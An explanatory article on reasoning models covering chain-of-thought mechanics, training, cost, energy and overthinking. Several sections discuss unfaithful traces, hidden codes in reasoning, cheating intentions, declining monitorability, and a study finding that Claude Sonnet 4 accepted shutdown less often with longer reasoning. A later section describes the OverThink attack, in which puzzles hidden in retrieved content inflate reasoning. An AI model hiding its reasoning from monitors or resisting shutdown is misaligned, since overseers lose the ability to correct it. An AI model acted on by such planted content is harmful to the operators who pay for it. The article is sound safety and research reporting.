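# Risks of AI reasoning models: computational cost, unfaithful reasoning and safe deployment

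## What a reasoning model does before it answers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate text before its final answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought (CoT) or a reasoning trace. It can run to thousands of tokens, the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes. The leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4, all produce such traces.

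The extra text makes models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve other software. But it takes time and electricity to generate, and providers bill for it. It can also misstate how the model reached its answer, and a fluent trace can persuade a reader that a wrong answer is right. Developers rely on traces to catch misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, count this monitoring among the most valuable tools for overseeing advanced AI systems, and they collect evidence that it is getting weaker.

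### Tokens and forward passes

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model sends those numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. One trip through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes.

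Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, which limits how many dependent steps a single pass can hold. Take 17 × 24 − 39. The subtraction has to wait for the product. A current model can probably fit a sum this small into one pass, but a calculation with many hundreds of dependent steps will outrun a fixed stack. Writing gets round the limit. Once "408" stands in the text, the next pass takes it in at the bottom layer, and the whole stack is free for the subtraction. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, they point out that written tokens are the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. (Some newer designs run the same layers in a loop, which loosens the restriction.)

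*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that the number of layers limits how many serial computations a transformer can perform without a trace, and that writing T steps raises the limit to T. The proof assumes some standard conjectures of complexity theory. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model can still solve only a class of comparatively simple problems. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), which treats each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, finds a similar limit for short traces.

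Early experiments fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes one from 2021, in which researchers trained a six-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The model solved 20.6% of them when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it had to answer directly. In the 2026 study's own tests, however, written steps helped on inherently sequential problems but made no difference on problems that a model can work on in parallel.

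### Trace, action, answer and summary

Suppose a user gives the same sum to a reasoning model that can use a calculator. The table shows the resulting pieces of text. The wording is invented, but commercial systems divide the text this way.

| Piece | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A shop receives 17 crates of 24 jars, and 39 jars are broken. How many are whole? | The user |
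| Raw trace | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408 jars. Less 39 is 369. Check with the calculator. | The model, before it acts or answers |
| Tool call | calculate(17 * 24 − 39) | The model; outside software runs it and returns 369 |
| Answer | 369 jars are whole. | The model, for the user |
| Summary | Found the total number of jars, subtracted the broken ones and checked the result. | A model that rewrites the raw trace |

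The tool call makes something happen outside the model. Using a calculator is harmless, but the model can use the same mechanism to delete files or send money. Of the model's outputs, readers most easily mistake the summary for something else. The summary leaves out 340 and 68, so it would not show an error in either number.

Users of commercial models mostly see summaries. Anthropic tells programmers that the reasoning text its service returns is never the raw trace. The raw text still exists, and in a sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, reasoning accounts for 312 of the 348 output tokens. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a downloadable open model that writes its trace, tool calls and answer into separate channels. Programs that run it should keep the trace while a tool call is pending and discard it after the final answer.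 Anthropic likewise asks programmers to return reasoning unaltered during tool use, because it contains the reasons for the calls.

### How training produces long reasoning

The technique began as a way of phrasing prompts. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples before a question. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, then wrote out its steps and reached the best accuracy yet recorded on GSM8K. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school students, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. It also reports that o1's accuracy kept rising as the model spent longer on a problem. The Chinese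 company DeepSeek published a full training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and released the models to the public. By 2026 the amount of reasoning had become a setting. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and OpenAI offers six for GPT-5.6, starting at none. The setting influences how much a model reasons but doesn't fix a length, and Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At any level, a Claude model may skip the reasoning on an easy request.

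DeepSeek's first model, R1-Zero, shows the training in its barest form. The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program then compared each final answer with the known solution or, for programming problems, ran the code against tests. An attempt earned one reward for being right and another, of equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the proper markers. Each attempt *i* then received a score relative to its group:

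A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer, those four score about +1.73 each and the other twelve about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the four correct attempts and less likely to produce the text of the rest. If all 16 are right, they all get the same score, so the model learns nothing from the question.

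Over 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not taught it these behaviors. They probably emerged because attempts in which the model corrects its errors end in right answers more often, so the training reinforces the text that led to those answers.

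The grader checks only the final answer and the markers, not whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. An attempt in which the written steps produced 369 gets the same reward as one in which the model had already computed 369 in the first pass and then wrote arithmetic that led to it. The reward does favour text that helps the model reach right answers, but text can help without accurately describing the computation.

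Korbak and colleagues observe that a reward based only on outcomes has the advantage of not penalizing a trace for containing an intention to cheat, so such intentions may appear in the trace even when training has removed them from the answers. OpenAI gave the same reason for not training o1's traces to comply with its content policies.

Outcome rewards did not ensure readable text either. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

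### Legible, correct, faithful, monitorable

A trace can be good in four different ways, which people often confuse. To see how they differ, suppose the prompt about the jars also contains a stray line from an answer key, "369", and somebody wants to know whether the model used it.

Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the prompt's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. The grade doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. "17 × 24 is 418, less 39 is 379, and ten more jars usually break, so 369" is perfectly legible, even though it is wrong and conceals that the number came from the key.

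A trace is correct if its steps and result are right. The flawless working from the table would still be correct if it were encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and if the model had in fact copied its answer from the key. But a person could not read the encoded trace, and decoding it would not reveal the copying.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. If a model ignores the key, takes 17 × 4 to be 58 and so answers 359, a trace that records the slip in a private shorthand is faithful but neither correct nor legible. Davies and Bearman list three ways for a trace to be unfaithful: the model may compose a justification for an answer it already has, use the written tokens to support computation that the words do not describe, or hide a code in the wording. Emmons and colleagues stress that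 nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers use indirect tests instead. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes one in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and look for it in the trace.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can infer specified properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its actions or both. A monitor is a second model or a classifier that flags problems. Suppose the trace is in Chinese and translates as "The key has 369, use that; the calculator agrees", although the model never called the calculator. An English-speaking user cannot follow the trace, and its last clause is false, but a monitor that handles Chinese will still detect the use of the key. Monitorability therefore always depends on the property and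 the monitor in question. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tests it in two Gemma models by changing the input, confirming that the behaviour changes, and checking whether the monitor can infer the corresponding change in reasoning. Some definitions are broader. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute counts any available evidence about what a system is doing, whether or not it comes from a trace.

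Amii concludes from the hint tests and similar experiments that nobody should use traces to ensure safety. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete but still want developers to monitor them, as one layer among several. Their position is stronger for detecting misbehaviour, since a trace that contains "Let's hack" is useful evidence however much else it omits. But Amii's warning holds when a trace looks harmless. As Korbak and colleagues also concede, such a trace is weak evidence of harmless behaviour, particularly on easy tasks, where the model may not have needed to write anything down.

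Legibility has so far held up better than monitorability. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, Emmons and colleagues found that five reasoning models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum legibility score on hard problems the models had solved. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind still describes the traces of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, as legible but finds the model harder to monitor than its predecessors. They also quote OpenAI's admission of "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's traces. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitorability will keep declining as models become more capable.

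### Who reads a trace

Users need text they can follow and check to decide whether to believe an answer, and they usually get a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring when it decided to withhold o1's raw reasoning traces.

The developer wants to see the model's unedited reasoning. According to Korbak and colleagues, it can reveal, for example, that the model failed a test because of a bug in the testing software, that it has noticed it is being evaluated, or that it shows early signs of a goal nobody intended.

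Automated monitors can read far more than people could. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that a monitor may review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its trace, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. To do so, it needs evidence of the particular thing it is looking for before the action runs, rather than a pleasant explanation.

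If users could see raw traces, developers would come under pressure to train the traces to look safe, and that training could remove evidence that monitoring depends on. Korbak and colleagues therefore don't recommend for or against showing them. Davies and Bearman propose a narrower form of access, limited to qualified outsiders such as accredited researchers and government evaluators.

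## The price, delay and energy of reasoning

Companies that sell access to reasoning models charge by the token, usually with a higher price for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. They bill reasoning at the output price, even when the user never sees it. The cost of a request is therefore:

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, a 300-token answer costs $0.003. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the output costs $0.053, nearly eighteen times as much. These figures exclude the input, which costs the same either way.

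Suppose the reasoning also raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. Over 100 requests, the customer pays $5.00 more and gets ten more correct answers, so each extra correct answer costs $0.50. A buyer deciding whether to switch reasoning on needs this figure rather than the average cost per correct answer. The average is under seven cents because it spreads the whole output bill over all 80 correct answers, including about 70 that the model could have got right without reasoning for a fraction of a cent each.

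The bill can grow faster when a model works in many steps with tools. After each tool call, the model rereads any reasoning the program has kept, and the customer pays for it again as input. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning at each of ten steps and the program keeps all of it, the model writes 50,000 tokens but rereads 225,000. At a hypothetical input price of $2 per million tokens, rereading adds $0.45 to the $0.50 cost of writing the reasoning, before any discount for repeated input.

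### How much of the bill is reasoning

In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) calculated what share of real bills goes to reasoning. They assembled 151 runs of 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge and following instructions. For commercial models, they took accuracy, token counts and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. They ran several open models themselves. The prices date from late May 2026.

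They define the reasoning cost share as the cost of the reasoning tokens divided by the total cost of input, reasoning and answer. The median across the runs with reasoning was 94.7%, and several runs exceeded 99%. The hypothetical request above has a share of 94% before counting input, so it is fairly typical. Shares were lower mainly when the model reasoned at low effort or wrote a long answer. A high share doesn't prove waste, since the reasoning may have made the answer right. However, models often continue reasoning after they have reached their answer.

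The reasoning share rises with the effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, moving OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort raised the share from 76.7% to 85.5% and raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. The table shows this increase in effort and five others. The token ratios are calculated from the efficiency scores that Wani and colleagues published.

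| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond (science) | High to extra-high | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Medium to extra-high | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Medium to extra-high | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra-high | 3.3 | −0.5 |
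| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond (science) | High to maximum | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to maximum | 1.6 | +2.4 |

The growth in tokens is much too large to be noise, but the changes in accuracy are small enough that they might be. On GPQA Diamond, 0.3 points is less than one question and 1.7 points is about three. The AIME has only 30 questions, so 2.3 points is also less than one question. The table is good evidence that the top settings add little accuracy on these tests, and weaker evidence that they reduce it.

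Switching reasoning on at all makes a bigger difference, though how much depends on the task. Wani and colleagues divide the gain in accuracy, in points, by the multiple by which generated tokens increase. The average ratio was highest on the AIME and also exceeded 1 on LiveCodeBench and an instruction-following test. It was low on MMLU-Pro, probably because extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. This fits the earlier finding that written steps help most on sequential problems.

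The hypothetical model gains 10 points of accuracy for 17.7 times the tokens, a ratio of 0.57. Wani and colleagues would call that marginal, though fifty cents may be a good price for a correct answer. At their threshold of 1, a point of accuracy is worth one more multiple of the original token count. They describe this threshold as a convention that users should adjust.

The paper's three authors work for Lenovo, which sells servers. The paper also reports that open models cost 2 to 26 times less to run on owned hardware than through a cloud service. That comparison assumes the hardware stays busy. A company with occasional traffic would pay more per token on its own hardware, so the cloud might still be cheaper.

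### Delay and memory

A model generates its tokens one after another, so reasoning delays the answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at about 140 tokens a second when handling one request at a time on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, a 300-token answer takes about two seconds, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning add about 36 more. If the service hides the reasoning, the user sees nothing during that time, so Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, measured the time to the first visible token rather than to the first token of any kind.

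Long traces also fill the server's memory. Each forward pass uses numbers the model computed for every earlier token. Servers store these numbers in the key-value cache because recomputing them each time would be slow. The cache grows with every token and empties when the request ends. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models of the same size. In extreme cases, the reasoning models' cache use varied between 3% and 70% of capacity, while the ordinary models' use typically stayed below 3%.

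Memory limits how many requests a server can handle at once. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one H100, Verma found that the cache could hold 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each or seven of 32,768. Verma calculated these limits and did not test them by overloading the server. Once the cache is full, new requests have to wait for space (*KARA*, 2026).

Serving a request is cheap only when many requests share the server. Verma estimated the GPU cost of Qwen3-8B at $7.96 per million output tokens when the server took one request at a time, and at $0.063 when it ran many together and admitted new ones continuously. Long reasoning traces reduce how many requests can share a server, so one user's reasoning can slow down other users' requests and raise the cost of serving them.

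Uneven lengths make this worse. When Li and colleagues sent requests in batches, the easy ones finished early and most of the hardware sat idle until a few hard ones ended. A server that admits new requests as old ones finish should leave less hardware idle.

### When a limit cuts off the answer

Operators usually cap the number of tokens a model may write for one request. If the model reaches the cap while it is still reasoning, the customer pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

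Verma tested caps on response length with Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of math word problems used in the early chain-of-thought experiments. Reasoning mode was off, so the model wrote only a worked answer. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59.2% of the responses were incomplete and accuracy was 51.55%. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% were incomplete and accuracy was 93.18%. In a separate run with reasoning mode on and the 256-token cap, the reasoning used all 256 tokens every time, so the model never wrote a final answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

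A high token cap barely lengthens responses to easy problems, because the model stops when it has finished. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average response from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens and changed seven of 1,319 answers.

Hard problems take more energy to solve. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran open models on seven benchmarks with caps of roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Switching reasoning on raised the average share of truncated responses from 3% to 17%. The four Qwen configurations that lost most from reasoning had 25% to 62% of their responses cut off. Yang and Armour then reran four models with higher caps. Scores on the 2026 AIME rose by 7 to 25 points, the models used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four to first. When reasoning appears to lower a benchmark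 score, the token cap may therefore be the cause.

Asking a model to be brief does not replace an enforced cap. When Verma's prompts asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to 256 tokens, it used 433 on average, and when they allowed 1,024, it used 735. Accuracy hardly changed. The model seems to have reasoned at a length that suited the problem, whatever the prompt requested. The effort settings of commercial models don't guarantee a length either.

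### Energy with and without reasoning

The cleanest way to measure the energy that reasoning uses is to run the same model on the same hardware with reasoning on and off. Yang and Armour compared 44 such pairs of runs. Reasoning multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average. It raised the score by a median of 4.5 points but lowered it in eight pairs. Results varied widely between model families. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, while Alibaba's Qwen models lost 0.7, partly because some outputs were truncated. The energy figures count only the electricity that the GPUs used.

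*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports the energy used by the whole machine, about 59% of which went to the GPU. One model used 87 watt-hours (Wh) per AIME problem with reasoning on and 49.5 Wh with it off. On MATH-500, an easier set, it used 14.9 Wh with reasoning on and 12.3 Wh with it off. The gap is narrow because the model still wrote about 6,000 tokens per AIME problem with reasoning off, apparently doing much of its working in the answer instead. Energy per token was almost identical in the two modes, so the model used more energy with reasoning on because it wrote more text.

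Yang and Armour found that late tokens can use more energy than early ones. In their longest runs, energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens and the last. As the cache filled, fewer requests could share a GPU that still drew nearly full power. The two results are compatible, because traces of around 10,000 tokens may be too short to show the effect, particularly on a lightly loaded machine.

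Nobody outside the companies can measure the energy use of the leading commercial models directly, so researchers estimate it. In a Microsoft study, *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) simulated busy servers running large open models. They estimated that a typical query, with a median of 300 output tokens, uses 0.31 Wh and that a long reasoning query, with a median of 5,000, uses 3.91 Wh. Their model assumes that a server keeps a constant speed beyond 4,000 tokens, which they say probably understates the energy of very long responses. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment, which gave 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh (range 1.1 to 34 Wh) for a reasoning answer. Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from a single modelling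 study, so they are not independent of one another.

| Source | Without reasoning | With reasoning | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | Baseline | About 3.7 times the baseline | Measured; GPUs only |
| *Where Does the Energy Go?* | 49.5 Wh per AIME problem | 87 Wh per AIME problem | Measured; the whole machine |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh per typical query | 3.91 Wh per long query | Modelled; server, cooling and other building overhead |
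| Bahi | 0.34 Wh per short chat answer | 4.7 Wh per reasoning answer | Mostly modelled; server and building overhead, but no idle machines |

The rows are not directly comparable. The measured AIME runs used about 30 joules per token, roughly ten times what the estimate by Oviedo and colleagues implies. Serving conditions could explain the gap, since Oviedo and colleagues found that tests without production techniques, such as running many requests together, overstated energy by a factor of 4 to 20. The ratios in the first two rows also compare one model in two modes on the same problems, while those in the last two compare a long reasoning task with an ordinary chat. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, compares different models of similar size and reports ratios from 1.7 to 14.3.

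A small number of long requests can account for most of the electricity an AI service uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service with a billion queries a day needs 0.7 gigawatt-hours daily, or 1.7 if a tenth of the queries are long. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) models AI use at Australian universities and finds that the most demanding 10% of requests draw about 60% of the electricity. A university that multiplied a published "typical" figure by its number of prompts would underestimate its present consumption by a factor of about 3.4.

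Figures per request also leave out training. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), reinforcement learning for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, processed 33 times as many tokens as for the ordinary version. Most of the extra energy went into generating the model's practice attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

Electricity is nevertheless a small part of what a customer pays. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, 3.91 Wh costs less than a tenth of a cent, while the 5,000 reasoning tokens in the hypothetical bill cost five cents. Hardware is a larger expense than electricity. Yang and Armour estimate that the GPUs for one modest workload cost $24,000 to $34,000, while the electricity to run them costs $500 to $1,700 a year.

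### Inputs that inflate the bill

The length of a model's reasoning depends on its input, so an outsider who controls part of the input can raise the cost. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid demanding but irrelevant problems in material that an application might retrieve, such as a web page or a code repository. The model worked on the hidden problem in its reasoning and then answered the user's question as usual. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the attack increased OpenAI's o1 from 160 to 7,440 reasoning tokens per question, a 46-fold increase, and o1 still answered every question correctly.

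The attack is hard to notice because the answer looks normal and the reasoning is often hidden. Users with a flat subscription don't see the bill, since the company that runs the application pays it. The ratio of 46 is extreme, partly because the original questions needed little reasoning. Under the most effective version of the attack, three coding agents used 2.8 to 12.7 times their normal amount of reasoning, and their programs still passed all the tests. Newer models were not more resistant. Anthropic's Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens under attack as its Claude 3.7 from early 2025.

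Kumar and colleagues tried several defences with little success. Three detectors of malicious prompts, some commercial and some open, flagged nothing because the hidden problems contain nothing forbidden. Filtering the retrieved text with another model eliminated the extra reasoning in one version of the attack, but it also removed material the reasoning model needed, so accuracy fell.

Spending limits don't need to recognise an attack to work. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes several for agents: a token budget for each turn and each session, a maximum number of tool calls, and a stop once the total cost passes a threshold. The software checks each limit before it calls the model again, but one very long response could still overshoot the threshold, so an operator also needs a cap on each response. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) sets one cap for the whole task, so an agent that retries,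 restarts or changes its name gets no new allowance.

A fixed budget limits the loss from an attack but does not prevent it. *OTora* (2026) notes that a tight budget cuts off legitimate long tasks, while a loose one leaves room for an attack that uses resources slowly over many steps. No fixed budget avoids both problems. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) favors budgets that adapt to the difficulty of the task, though it notes that their resistance to adaptive attackers is mostly untested. An attacker could also try to make a task look difficult. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's own question, which the attacker cannot edit. Another option in *OTora* is to ask the user for confirmation when a task reaches its limit, which would interrupt a legitimate long task but allow it to continue.

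### When reasoning is cheaper than the alternative

Reasoning is worth buying when an error costs more than it takes to avoid one:

cost of an error > extra cost of reasoning ÷ gain in accuracy

In the hypothetical case, the right-hand side is $0.05 ÷ 0.10, or $0.50 per avoided error. That buys 30 seconds of work from an employee who costs $60 an hour. A bug in a program or a mistake in a contract nearly always takes longer than that to find and repair, so reasoning easily pays for itself. It doesn't when software sorts millions of messages and a misplaced one costs a cent. The gain in accuracy matters as much as the price. If the same five cents raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, each avoided error would cost almost $17.

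The comparison with human work depends mostly on checking. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a task takes the same employee 20 minutes, or $20, and that checking a model's answer takes five minutes, or $5. The employee redoes the task whenever the answer is wrong. Without reasoning, the model is wrong 30% of the time, and the average cost is $0.003 + $5 + 0.3 × $20, or about $11.00. With reasoning it is wrong 20% of the time, and the average falls to about $9.05. Five cents of reasoning saves $1.95, and either way the model is much cheaper than the employee alone. Even if a hostile input multiplied the reasoning by 40, the extra $1.95 would only cancel that saving. (An automated monitor that reads the trace would add a bill of its own.)

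The example assumes that the employee catches every wrong answer. If some get through, their cost must be added to the total, and it may be far more than $20. Tests can catch many errors in a program, but there is no quick test for much legal or medical advice.

A buyer also needs to know how much reasoning improves accuracy on the actual task, which a benchmark may not predict. Wani and colleagues recommend testing a representative sample at medium or high effort first, and raising the effort only if the accuracy gain justifies the extra tokens and delay. For agents, they suggest reserving reasoning for steps such as planning, calculation, programming and verification, and turning it off for routine work such as retrieving documents or formatting text.

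## When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer wastes tokens and sometimes replaces that answer with a wrong one. Researchers call both problems overthinking. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by the model's final answer. Overthinking is redundant, or "verbose", if the model still ends with the right answer, and harmful if it ends with a wrong one. Cutting the extra reasoning saves tokens in both cases, and in the harmful case it also preserves the right answer.

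### Finding the point where the answer settles

Researchers test when a model had its answer by cutting off a finished reasoning trace at many different points. At each cut, they add the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from what is left. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut each trace about every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers at each cut, since a single answer might be right by luck.

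The table shows invented results for the earlier problem about 17 crates of 24 jars, 39 of them broken. The right answer is 369.

| Tokens kept | What the trace has just done | Right answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 4 |
| 400 | Found that 17 × 24 is 408 | 12 |
| 800 | Subtracted 39 to get 369 | 16 |
| 1,200 | Checked the subtraction | 16 |
| 1,600 | Redone the product and got 418 | 6 |
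| 2,000 | Settled on 379 | 2 |

Guan and colleagues take the earliest cut with the highest accuracy as their reference point, which here is 800 tokens. They then calculate two figures:

overthinking ratio = tokens after the reference point ÷ all reasoning tokens = 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 60%

accuracy loss = accuracy at the reference point − accuracy at the end = 16/16 − 2/16 = 87.5 points

The tokens from 800 to 1,200 are redundant, and the harm comes after that.

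Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, instead count reasoning as surplus after the earliest step at which the model's trial answer matches its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. The model in the example would probably not give 379 until about 1,600 tokens, so only a fifth of the trace would count as surplus. The percentages from the two studies therefore measure different things.

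### How much reasoning comes too late

Min and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science benchmarks. Depending on the model, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer.

Guan and colleagues tested six open models on 963 questions from AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, with 16 traces per question. The overthinking ratio averaged 64.3%. Accuracy was 9.03 points lower at the end of the trace than at the reference point. The average drop for each model ranged from 5.64 points for Qwen3-30B to 13.40 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

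The largest accuracy losses did not come from the most redundant traces. On MATH-500, 78.8% of the tokens came after the reference point, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, 61.4% came after it, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points. Most late steps in a trace changed nothing, but among those that did make a difference, declines became more common relative to improvements.

No deployed system could stop at this reference point, because finding it requires the correct answer, the complete trace and 16 trial answers at every cut. The nine-point gap is between real models and perfect hindsight, so a practical method could recover only part of it.

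The figures are also somewhat inflated, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly due to luck. When Guan and colleagues used only four of the 16 answers at each cut, the average ratio rose to 74.7% and the loss to 11.1 points. Both would probably be lower with more than 16 answers. Luck should matter most on GPQA Diamond, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

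Caldarella and colleagues take one answer at each point where they cut the reasoning and treat the first correct one as the best stopping point, which makes lucky guesses a bigger problem. By this measure, perfect stopping would raise Qwen3's score from 58.3% to 91.7% on the 2025 AIME and by 22.1 points to 77.9% on GPQA. Guessing can't fully explain these results, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. In the study's tests with images, harmful overthinking was also less common on multiple-choice questions (11%) than on free-form ones (24%), the opposite of what guessing would produce. Harmful overthinking is therefore real, but its size is uncertain.

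In the image tests, harmful changes often happened because the model misread the picture on a second look or changed its answer without a good reason. Arithmetic mistakes caused few of them. One model was asked what would decrease in a food web if the gulls disappeared. It correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though it explained that herring would increase.

### Tasks on which accuracy falls with length

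The best-known evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy comes from Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They designed tasks to provoke the effect. In the simplest, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. When the irrelevant material was snippets of Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy on the Python version improved with longer reasoning.

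In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, when it reasoned briefly, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Those factors sound plausible but predict little. Adding examples of students with known grades largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not make answers worse.

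Gema and colleagues asked for larger or smaller reasoning budgets in one set-up. In another, they let the model choose how long to reason, generated five responses to each question and sorted them by length. The sorted results look more dramatic. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest responses and 30% for the longest. But a reader of the forum post *Inverse scaling in test time compute* objected that confusion might cause both the length and the errors. Microsoft's *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) supports this objection, as it found that unusually long responses can indicate that a model is struggling.

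The objection is strong against the results sorted by response length but weak against those where researchers set the reasoning budget. When researchers choose the budget and average over every response, a model's confusion on particular questions can't explain why it does worse with a larger budget. Opus 4 did worse on the counting task with more reasoning in both set-ups, so the extra reasoning probably did cause errors there. On logic-grid puzzles, all the models shown in detail did worse in their longer responses, but Opus 4's performance recovered at the largest requested budgets.

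The study also asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. This was the clearest trend among 15 safety-related tasks. Most of the tasks showed flat or noisy results, so the finding is not evidence that longer reasoning generally makes models less safe, but it is a reason to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths.

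Newer models still show some declines in accuracy as responses get longer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the sorting test and found that when the prompt contained misleading material, longer responses were less accurate for every model and benchmark. Without that material, accuracy fell with length on two benchmarks and rose on two. Confusion may again explain part of the pattern.

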